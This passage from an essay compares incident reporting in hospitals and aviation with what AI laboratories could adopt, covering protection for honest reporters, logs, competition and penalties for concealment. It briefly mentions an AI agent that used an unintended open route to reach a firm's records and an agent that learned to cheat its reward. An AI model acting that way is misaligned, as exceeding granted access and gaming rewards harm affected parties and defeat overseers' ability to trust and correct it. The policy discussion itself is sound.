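Hospitals provide similar evidence. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected better-run hospital units to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but found that they recorded more. Another researcher, who didn't know the figures, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the more open units had higher recorded rates. Edmondson concluded that their nurses were probably reporting more errors rather than making more. She studied only eight units, so the result is only suggestive. When the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation, new claims fell by about a third. Claims may have been falling for other reasons too,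 but the policy didn't bring the increase in lawsuits that many doctors had feared.

This creates a difficulty for Sharma, who admires how airlines share reports and hospitals review deaths, and would like AI engineers to do the same. Those practices depend on protecting the people who speak. Most American states, for example, keep a hospital's internal reviews out of malpractice trials. If an engineer could lose her licence for what she disclosed, she might disclose less than she does now.

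Aviation handles this by treating honest mistakes differently from deliberate wrongdoing. A pilot who misreads a clearance and reports the mistake keeps her licence, but one who flies drunk or falsifies a record does not. Blame is useful against deliberate wrongdoing because the person knows she is doing wrong and can stop. It does little good after an honest mistake, since the person did not choose to be careless and may be the only one who can warn others. In the server case, suppose the colleague remembers the open route halfway through the run. If he expects punishment, he may close it quietly and hope that nothing has gone through. He is more likely to tell the others, who can then check where the agent has been, if he expects to be protected. He should lose that protection if he knows about the route and hides it.

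### How far this applies to AI laboratories

AI companies depend less on confessions than airlines did in 1974, because their computers can log everything an agent does. OpenAI found much of the evidence about Hugging Face in such logs. But logs don't show that an engineer had doubts about a reward, or that she skipped a test to meet a deadline. Someone also has to read the logs, and an employee who is afraid of what they might show may not do so.

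Competition is a greater obstacle. Airlines fly many of the same aircraft, so a warning from one is useful to the others and gives away few secrets. A detailed account of how an agent learned to cheat might reveal how a company trains its models. A neutral body like NASA could remove some of those details, but so few companies build frontier models that removing names might not hide who made the report.

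Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to avoid accidents, because they are on the aircraft. An AI researcher usually isn't exposed to the harm in the same way, and she may own shares that rise when her company moves quickly. Protection for honest reports can't replace the pilot's incentive, so AI companies would probably need stronger penalties than aviation does for concealment and for ignoring warnings. Those penalties should fall most heavily on managers, because they decide what happens to a report.

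The company can still be made to pay for the harm. If the colleague reports the open route too late to save the accounting firm's records, his employer can promise not to punish him and also compensate the firm in full.
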